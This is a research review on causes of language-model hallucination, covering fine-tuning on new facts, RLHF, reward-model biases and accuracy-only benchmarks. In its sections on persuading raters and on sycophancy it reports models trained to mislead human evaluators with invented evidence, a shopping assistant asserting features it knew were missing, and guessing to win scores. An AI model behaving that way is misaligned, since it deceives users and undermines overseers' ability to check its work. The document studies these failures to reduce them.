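Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* To find out which facts the model already knew, they collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different sets of worked examples as prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct. By this standard, 36% of the facts in their collection were unknown.

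They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions with correct answers. The share of facts the model didn't already know varied from none to all. The test questions covered different facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining. It always gave an answer, so any drop in correct answers meant an equal rise in wrong ones.

| Facts in the fine-tuning set | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy, trained to the end |
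|---|---|---|
| Known, but not reliably | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Half known, half unknown | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| All unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

With early stopping, training ended when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data. By then the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes the model had learned the whole set, and the unknown examples reduced its accuracy. When all the training examples were unknown, accuracy on facts that the original model had consistently got right fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

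Gekhman and colleagues summarise the relationship with a simple formula:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

Here *K* is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and *U* is the same share for unknown examples. Learning an unknown example therefore lowers accuracy by about as much as learning a known one raises it. The formula is approximate. For a model that has learned a fine-tuning set containing only unknown examples, it predicts an accuracy of 28.6%, a little above the measured 25.8%.

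The harm also spread to kinds of question not in the fine-tuning set. For instance, learning where unfamiliar places are could make a model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning to answer questions in general without any basis in its knowledge, as Schulman had suggested.

They also tried replacing the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%.

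### What a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested more directly what a model does with questions it can't answer. They reasoned that a model has trouble learning the individual answers to unfamiliar finetuning examples but easily learns what those answers tend to look like. It should then give a similar answer whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

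In one experiment, Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. The answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, whatever the correct answer was.

They then fine-tuned the model on trivia questions in three ways. When every example had its correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the answer to each unfamiliar example was replaced with "I don't know", the model gave that response more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third version had just as many "I don't know" examples but didn't reserve them for unfamiliar questions, and the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Whether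 the "I don't know" examples match what the model doesn't know therefore matters more than how many there are.

Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options earned 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed if abstaining also lost 3 points and abstained if doing so scored 0.

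Reward models can hallucinate this way too. When all the unfamiliar answers in a reward model's training data were correct, it learned to rate unfamiliar answers as correct. Those ratings would then encourage a language model to keep producing such answers.

### Forgetting facts, or learning to guess?

The two sets of experiments measure different things. Gekhman and colleagues mainly found that models lost facts they had known, and a model can lose facts without developing a habit of guessing. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later argued in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that the loss is better understood as forgetting.

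They first reproduced the effect in three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Learning thousands of new facts lowered accuracy on old ones by about 15 percentage points from its peak, but fine-tuning only on known facts did not. They then taught a model which country each of up to a million made-up places was in. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

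Learning about a million places with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning about a million places named with codes lowered it by at most 4. Mixing pieces of code into the realistic names gave intermediate results. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way, so learning about Bergadena disturbs what it has stored about Milan. A habit of asserting unknown facts would not explain the results, because both kinds of name should then have caused the damage. Nor would a lack of room in the model, since the damage should then have depended mainly on the number of new facts.

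One remedy, self-distillation, penalises the model during fine-tuning when its predictions move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. It reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all of the new facts.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested models of up to 32 billion parameters. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject, and taught the models about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of those 2,000 people. For one type of fact, such as universities, they replaced the known facts with facts about people the models had never encountered.

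The models were then tested on what they had learned about the other 1,000 people. For the type of fact that had been replaced, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy was 74% lower, in relative terms, than when all the fine-tuning facts were familiar. For the other types, it was only about 3% lower. This happened after a single pass through the data, so stopping early may not help when all the examples of one type of fact are new to the model.

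The fine-tuned models gave less weight to the person's name and more to the surrounding words. *PRISM* (2026) cites a similar finding by Ghosal and colleagues, that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can lead a model to give generic but plausible answers even when it has the right one. Dang and colleagues brought their smaller models' accuracy almost back to normal by ending the fine-tuning with a batch of familiar facts, a fifth of the total. The batch did not include the tested facts, so the models had probably kept those facts but had trouble retrieving them.

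Given these results, interference explains the loss of known facts better than a habit of guessing does. The results don't refute Schulman's claim, which was about questions a model cannot answer. Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts the model knew before fine-tuning, so abstaining was never the right response.

The best evidence that fine-tuning affects whether a model guesses or abstains comes from Kang and colleagues. Their models started with the same knowledge and saw the same unfamiliar questions, but guessed or abstained depending on the example answers used in fine-tuning. However, fine-tuning need not create the habit of guessing. Claude's answer about pickleball shows that a model may guess whenever it is just continuing text, and examples that always supply an answer don't teach it to stop.

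It is unclear how much this contributes to the errors of the most advanced models. Kang and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters, and Dang and colleagues left models of 70 billion or more to future work. Larger models know more, so a given set of fine-tuning examples should contain fewer facts that are new to them. Some developers also account for the problem. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta aligned the fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 with what the model had learned in pretraining.

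Schulman thought that examples can teach a model how to express uncertainty, but that teaching it when to do so takes reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder, he also pointed out that RLHF rewards whatever people find convincing, and a confident guess can be more convincing than an honest "I don't know".

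## Does training on human preferences reward confident false answers?

Schulman's remark suggests that the comparisons used in RLHF may be flawed. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about the capital of Australia. One answer is just "Canberra". The other names Sydney and adds that it is the country's largest and most iconic city. A rater who is in a hurry or doesn't know the capital may choose the second answer because it is fuller and sounds better informed. Preference training then makes the model more likely to write answers like it.

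If raters chose a confident false answer only a few times among thousands of sound choices, it would do little harm. The effect on the model depends on how often raters miss falsehoods and how strongly training amplifies their choices.

### From choices to behaviour

Developers usually fit a reward model's scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the gap between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

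P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Here *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give each answer an even chance of being chosen, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. The training penalty is −log *P*, as in pretraining, but here *P* is the probability the formula gave to the rater's choice (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*). The formula doesn't include whether an answer is true, so if raters choose a certain kind of false answer over the true one 60% of the time, the best-fitting reward model gives the false answer a higher score.

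When the language model trains on these scores, a second penalty stops it from moving too far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this training:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β*r*)

β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. Real training only approximates this result, but the formula shows how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

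### When a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's guesses on a set of hard questions are right 30% of the time. Raters compare each guess with "I don't know" and catch 40% of the false guesses. They always prefer the guess, whether or not it is true, unless they catch it as false.

The guess wins the 30% of comparisons in which it is right. It is wrong in the other 70%, but raters miss 60% of those errors, so it wins another 42% of all comparisons, for a total of 72%.

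If the reward model can't distinguish true guesses from false ones, it gives them all the same score. That score is 0.94 points above the score for "I don't know", which corresponds to a 72% chance of being preferred. Suppose the language model initially guesses on half of these questions and abstains on the rest. Training raises the share of guesses to 72% with β = 1, 87% with β = 2, and 99% with β = 5. Because training hasn't made the guesses more accurate, wrong answers rise from 35% of these questions to 69% at β = 5.

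More careful raters could prevent this, but they would have to catch most of the false guesses. If guesses are right 30% of the time and raters catch a share *c* of the false ones, the guess wins 1 − 0.7*c* of the comparisons, which falls below one half only when *c* exceeds 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. That threshold is 56% for guesses that are right 10% of the time and 83% for guesses that are right 40% of the time. Once guesses are right at least half the time, abstention can't win a majority however carefully raters check, even where errors are harmful.

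Real raters don't all behave like those in the example. Some may respect an honest "I don't know", which would lower the threshold, and some choose almost at random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that removing the least consistent raters from one dataset reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. People often lack settled views about harm, so factual questions should produce less of this noise. Random choices would also weaken the preference for guessing without reversing it. If a fifth of the raters in the example tossed a coin, the guess would still win about 68% of the time.

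### Hedged, plain and emphatic answers

A model can also give its best guess and add that it isn't sure. If raters rewarded such hedges when the answer was doubtful, preference training would teach models to say when they are unsure. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a bias against hedging at several stages of training.

Zhou and colleagues first compared models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the models used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, but afterward they used more expressions of certainty. They then gave an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project questions such as "What is the capital of X?", paired with the opening words of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. The replies stopped before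 naming a city, so the scores reflected only the wording.

The human choices in the datasets used to train that reward model showed a much smaller effect. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters therefore preferred plain statements to emphatic ones and liked hedged ones least. Some of this preference may be good judgement, since the comparison doesn't hold accuracy constant and the hedged answers could be worse in other ways.

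A preference for plain statements still encourages overconfidence because people read them as confident even without words like "certainly". Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of an AI system's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain, about as often as when it was emphatic. When the opening contained a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

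These were models from 2023 or earlier, but newer reward models penalise hedging too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the OpenAssistant model and one that led a public leaderboard. They measured how often each model scored a right answer higher than a wrong one. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the right answer lowered this accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The four newer models lost between 22.6 and 30.6 points. The older OpenAssistant model lost 9.4, but it started with lower accuracy and so had less to lose.

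The leaderboard's top reward model scored a hedged right answer to a maths question above a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both versions of an answer were wrong, the same model scored the hedged version higher in just 0.7% of cases. An ideal reward model would score the hedged version higher, since a wrong answer does less damage when it comes with a warning. Among the exceptions was a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time on one set of trivia questions.

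The bias is also fairly easy to remove. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each reward model's internal activity that separated hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted it. The average penalty for hedging a right answer almost disappeared, while the models' average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models scored direct answers higher on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. This suggests that a reward model, like a language model, can have a useful signal of its own uncertainty, masked by a general bias against hedging. Fein and colleagues did not train language models with the corrected scores, so the effect on hallucinations is unknown.

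### What happens to calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that preference training damages calibration. On a subset of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.7 percentage points after pretraining to 7.4 after reinforcement learning. Confidence here means the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, so the result doesn't depend on any certainty expressed in its answers.

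The formula for β may explain the loss of calibration. Suppose that a calibrated model gives one option 70% and another 30%, and that the reward model scores the first option one point higher. With β = 2, training raises the first option's probability to about 94%. The model's most probable answer is unchanged and is right just as often, but its probability no longer matches its accuracy. Calibration can therefore get worse without an increase in wrong answers, but developers lose information they could have used to decide when the model should abstain.

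Leng and colleagues studied the confidence that models state in words or numbers. They took pairs of answers from a standard test of reward models and attached a random confidence score to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. When two answers differed only in stated confidence, the reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, even if raters had originally rejected the answer. Preference-trained language models also stated high confidence more uniformly on a commonsense quiz than their predecessors did.

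It is less clear that the training made stated confidence less accurate. Leng and colleagues write that standard reinforcement learning worsened calibration, but they tested Llama 3 8B on six sets of questions with two ways of prompting, and its calibration error fell in nine of the twelve cases. For Mistral 7B, most changes were small and went in both directions.

One reason is that the models were already overconfident. After the training, Llama 3's accuracy on grade-school maths problems worked through step by step rose from 54.8% to 73.9%, and its calibration error fell from 43.7 to 25.7 points. Those figures imply that it stated nearly full confidence both before and after. The error shrank because the model got more answers right, but its stated confidence was no better a guide to which answers users should doubt.

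Leng and colleagues also tried to correct the bias during training by changing the reward:

reward = *r* + 2(*r* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5)

Here *r* is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, *m* is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average gains a point if the model states full confidence and loses one if it states none. The adjustment is reversed for an answer one point below average. On the commonsense quiz, this method cut Llama 3's calibration error from 17.3 points under standard training to 4.6, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 77%. It still relies on predicted approval to tell good answers from bad ones, so it would presumably reward high confidence in a falsehood that raters tend to miss.

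More recent tests by Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models still link confidence to correctness only weakly. They gave each reward model the same answer labelled with low, medium or high confidence, and measured how well its preferred label correlated with whether it could identify the right answer. The best of the five models reached a correlation of 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match, and the OpenAssistant model was at zero.

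### Persuading the raters

Preference training can also change the errors that raters have to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this on two tasks for which they already knew the correct results.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question answering then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own test cases. The raters earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after the reinforcement learning.

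For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with two reward models. One was trained on human judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers. They had too few human judgements to build a reward model for programming, so they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter coding model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. This imitated the raters, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

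| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely changed. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the wrong outputs had become harder to recognise. In the first reading setting, raters caught 59% of the errors before training and 35% afterwards, compared with the 50% they would have caught by guessing at random.

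The raters' comments suggest why. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the trained model made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the rater accepted the answer because of them. The trained coding model wrote programs with fewer functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read. Raters therefore relied on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

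Raters did not put less effort into checking the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on its programs. Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded the model for answers that were actually correct. The model's answers improved, and its errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

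Every catch rate in the experiment, before and after training, was below the 71% needed in the earlier example. The comparison is loose because raters in the experiment could not choose "I don't know". But if guesses are right 30% of the time, a fall in the catch rate from 59% to 35% would raise the guess's share of wins over "I don't know" from 59% to 76%. If developers then collected new comparisons from the trained model, the raters' choices would favour guessing more strongly than before.

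*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme case. Its title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. It studied shopping assistants based on Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which an earlier project had trained to satisfy users immediately. A user asked for a product with a particular feature, such as 5G support. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or left this unclear.

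When the information didn't show whether the product had the feature, the Llama 3 assistant claimed that it did 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. Its share of uncertain replies fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. When the information showed that the product didn't have the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. User satisfaction also rose, and more than 80% of the trained model's replies got the top rating.

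Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs by asking it the same question in multiple-choice form. Its answers suggested that it still knew what its information showed but had become less committed to reporting it. When the assistant knew that the feature was missing, its claims were closer to what Ren and colleagues call lying than to an honest mistake.

The reward in this experiment made the result likely, because users rated the assistant before finding out whether the product suited them. Ordinary preference training rewards a wider range of qualities. On a broader set of 2,400 advice scenarios, the same kind of training increased each of four forms of misleading language by only about 8 to 10 points. These smaller increases are also less certain, because an AI model did the labelling and people often disagreed with one another about the same categories.

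### Agreement and detail

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistaken view over a correct one. This sycophancy produces hallucinations even on questions the model can otherwise answer correctly.

Fein and colleagues repeated the test in 2026, using only questions for which the reward model gave its highest score to the right answer when the user offered no opinion. They then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. One of the newer models had the lowest rate and the old OpenAssistant model had the highest, but the Allen Institute's newer model still reached 58%. Subtracting a single direction from the model's activity had fixed hedging, but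 it did not fix this problem because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when such a bias in the reward spreads to the language model. Suppose the model agrees with a user's false belief in a share *p* of its answers. With light training, that share rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. The size of the change is roughly

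β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average score for agreeing − average score for correcting)

The middle term is largest when the model is about equally likely to agree with the user or correct them. It is close to zero when the model almost always corrects the user, so light preference training should cause little additional false agreement in those cases. With heavier training, a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can raise the share of false agreement even if corrections score better on average.

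The same algebra applies to any behaviour that raters favour, including guessing. In experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that agreement often received a higher reward and that the model's behaviour shifted in every configuration they tried. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep sycophancy from increasing.

Preference training can also increase errors simply by encouraging detail. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) argued in *FLAME* that standard rewards favour longer, more detailed answers without checking the details. Each added claim is another chance to be wrong. If every claim has a 95% chance of being true and errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has a 40% chance of containing a falsehood, and one with twenty has a 64% chance. FLAME addressed this by adding a separate reward for factual accuracy.

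Developers have since tried to correct the bias towards long answers, and some have overcorrected. In another of Fein and colleagues' tests, the OpenAssistant model scored a right maths answer above a wrong one 49.5% of the time when the right answer was concise and 83.7% of the time when it was padded. The newer models did worse when the right answer was padded. The Allen Institute's model, for example, fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. A reward for length therefore explains hallucinations less well in models trained with newer reward models than in those from 2023.

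### Evidence that preference training reduces errors

Preference training has also coincided with large improvements in truthfulness. The classic example is InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). On tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, such as summaries, GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

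InstructGPT had also been through supervised fine-tuning, so its improvement cannot be attributed to preference training alone. The version with only supervised fine-tuning invented information less often on those tasks than the final model did. GPT-4 is a clearer case. According to OpenAI's technical report, the pretrained model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but it was much better after RLHF. RLHF therefore made GPT-4 more truthful on this test, although it worsened the model's calibration on another. TruthfulQA covers well-known myths, which raters can recognise or look up, and the pretrained model presumably had both the myth and the correction in its training data. Preference training could teach it which one to state.

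Chaduvula and colleagues tested this more recently on seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that makes chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. They compared ordinary DPO with a version that corrected the preferences for factual accuracy. In that version, they swapped the two answers if the chosen one contained a hallucination and the rejected one did not, and they made the training push harder on every pair in which only one answer was factual.

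| Model | Before | After ordinary DPO | After fact-corrected DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

The figures are the share of answers with noticeable factual errors. Ordinary DPO raised this share in five models and lowered it in the two that started with the highest shares. Perhaps their errors were obvious enough for training on ordinary preferences to correct. The fact-corrected version produced a lower share than ordinary DPO in every model, and a lower share than the starting model in all but Gemma 2 2B.

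GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, both labelled the training answers and graded the results, so the trained models may partly have learned to satisfy that judge. However, Qwen2.5 14B also improved on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a check that depends less on GPT-4o-mini, with its share of correct answers rising from 50.0% to 58.5%. The starting models had already been through instruction training, so the table shows only the effect of a further round of preference training.

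Much of the disagreement between these results comes from how often raters caught errors. InstructGPT's raters could compare a summary with the text in front of them, and the fact-corrected preferences came from a judge whose task was to look for errors. Wen and colleagues' raters also had the passage, but it was thousands of words long and they had three minutes. Preference training is likely to reduce hallucinations when raters have time to check an answer, and to increase them when raters have to judge it by how it sounds. As models take on harder questions, raters will probably have to judge more answers by how they sound unless they get better tools or more time.

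How much this contributes to errors in the most advanced chatbots is uncertain. The experiments that isolate preference training mostly use models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the large developers publish little about their own comparisons. These developers can instruct raters to look up facts and can reward an honest "I don't know", and either practice would change how much the training rewards confident false answers.

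A reward for correctness, which needs no human rater, would mark every false guess as wrong. But whether the model learns to say "I don't know" depends on whether that response scores higher than a wrong answer.

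## Do tests and rewards that count only correct answers teach models to guess?

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model lacks the answer to a question about someone's birthday, answering "I don't know" scores zero, while guessing a date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses will get about three right and 997 wrong, and it will still rank above a model that always answers "I don't know."

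Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response on such a test, whatever the model believes about the answer. Each question has a finite list of plausible answers, and one of them would earn the point, so at least one must have some chance of being right. Giving that answer has an expected score above zero, while abstaining scores zero. According to the OpenAI preprint, web search doesn't remove this incentive, because a model whose search finds nothing still gains by guessing.

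The proof is simple, and students who have taken a multiple-choice exam will already know the result. Whether that result explains why chatbots hallucinate depends on how many tests count only correct answers and how much those tests influence training.

### How benchmarks score "I don't know"

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and websites called leaderboards rank models by their scores. In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards. Nine marked each response right or wrong and gave no credit for declining to answer. These included the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Another was SWE-bench, which runs tests on models' fixes for problems in real software.

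The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user meaningfully, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply containing a hallucination. Language models also grade several of the other benchmarks, and they sometimes accept a wrong answer if it is long enough, so those benchmarks can reward bluffing too.

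Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and abstaining would make little sense on some of them, such as IFEval, which checks whether a model can follow instructions like writing a summary without commas. But Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, finds the same scoring in four older benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. On the first two, which are multiple-choice, a model that picks options at random would average 25%, while one that always abstains would score zero. Ravikumar also cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of MMLU's questions, and a model gets no more credit for declining to answer a faulty question than for getting a sound one wrong.

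A separate test for hallucinations may do little to offset the reward for guessing on other tests. The OpenAI preprint contrasts hallucination with starting too many replies with "Certainly". One test is enough to fix the overuse of "Certainly" because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's scores on other tests, whereas a model that stops guessing loses points on almost every benchmark its developer reports.

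### How confident should a model be before it answers?

The usual remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only when

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, for example, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6.

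| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

(The preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2. This is a misprint, since a penalty of 2 produces a threshold of 67%, and the *Nature* version has the correct figure of 3.)

The rule is much older than language models. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) credits it to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Some human exams also use it, including India's engineering and medical entrance exams, and the American SAT used to.

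A test can create the same incentive without negative marks, by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their experiments because they found it easier to understand.

The formula doesn't determine the right penalty, because some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the maximum load of a lift. They therefore propose an open rubric, in which each question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do when they know the marking scheme. In the preprint, they add that the thresholds could even be chosen at random,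 because a model that can tell how likely it is to be right should do well at all of them.

### Two models with similar accuracy

SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark, has 4,326 short factual questions, such as in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues used it to compare two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. They first asked the questions without mentioning the scoring, then asked again, adding that only fully correct answers would receive credit and that the model should make its best guess if unsure.

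| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini was slightly ahead of GPT-5-mini on accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, but it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. OpenAI had published a similar comparison in 2025, in which o4-mini led by 24% to 22% on accuracy but was wrong on 75% of the questions, against 26% for the newer model. An accuracy leaderboard would rank o4-mini first in both comparisons. In the *Nature* figures, deducting a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

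The bottom row of the table suggests that GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When it could decline, it answered about 43% of the questions it attempted correctly. When it had to guess, its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points and its error share by 55.9, so only about 9% of the additional answers were right. Those additional correct answers were still enough to raise its accuracy above o4-mini's.

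### A safety check that lowers accuracy

If scoring by accuracy discourages abstention, it should also discourage developers from adopting methods that make a model abstain. Kalai and colleagues tested this in February 2026 by applying a simple consistency check to four of the leading models of the time, again using SimpleQA. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise, the user gets "I don't know". Wrong guesses tend to differ, as they did for Adam Kalai's birthday.

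The table shows results for questions that did not state how answers would be scored. The error shares are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Error share | Error share with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
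| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers for every 7 right ones it lost. Most people would probably accept that trade, but it lowers accuracy, so a developer trying to top an accuracy leaderboard would reject it. The same is true of the other three models. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the check improved every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.28 points per question.

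Kalai and colleagues then repeated the experiment with open rubrics. Telling the models about a 1-point penalty raised all four scores, and GPT-5's went from 0.05 to 0.18. Adding the check raised GPT-5's score further, to 0.30. The check also helped the other models, and it helped at penalties of 3 and 9.

With no penalty for wrong answers, the open rubric instructed the models to always guess. The check still raised GPT-5's accuracy from 50% to 51% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 71% to 73%. But Kalai and colleagues used a different check in this condition. When its two answers disagreed, the model picked the better one instead of abstaining. A developer could use that version to raise accuracy on an ordinary leaderboard too, without an open rubric. The experiment therefore shows that one method can adapt to whatever scoring the question states, but it is mainly the penalty that makes abstaining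 worthwhile.

The open rubrics also showed that the models were overconfident. They generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

### The same incentive in reinforcement learning

A benchmark can affect a model only by influencing the people who build the model. Reinforcement learning with a correctness reward changes the model directly, and it usually scores answers the same way benchmarks do.

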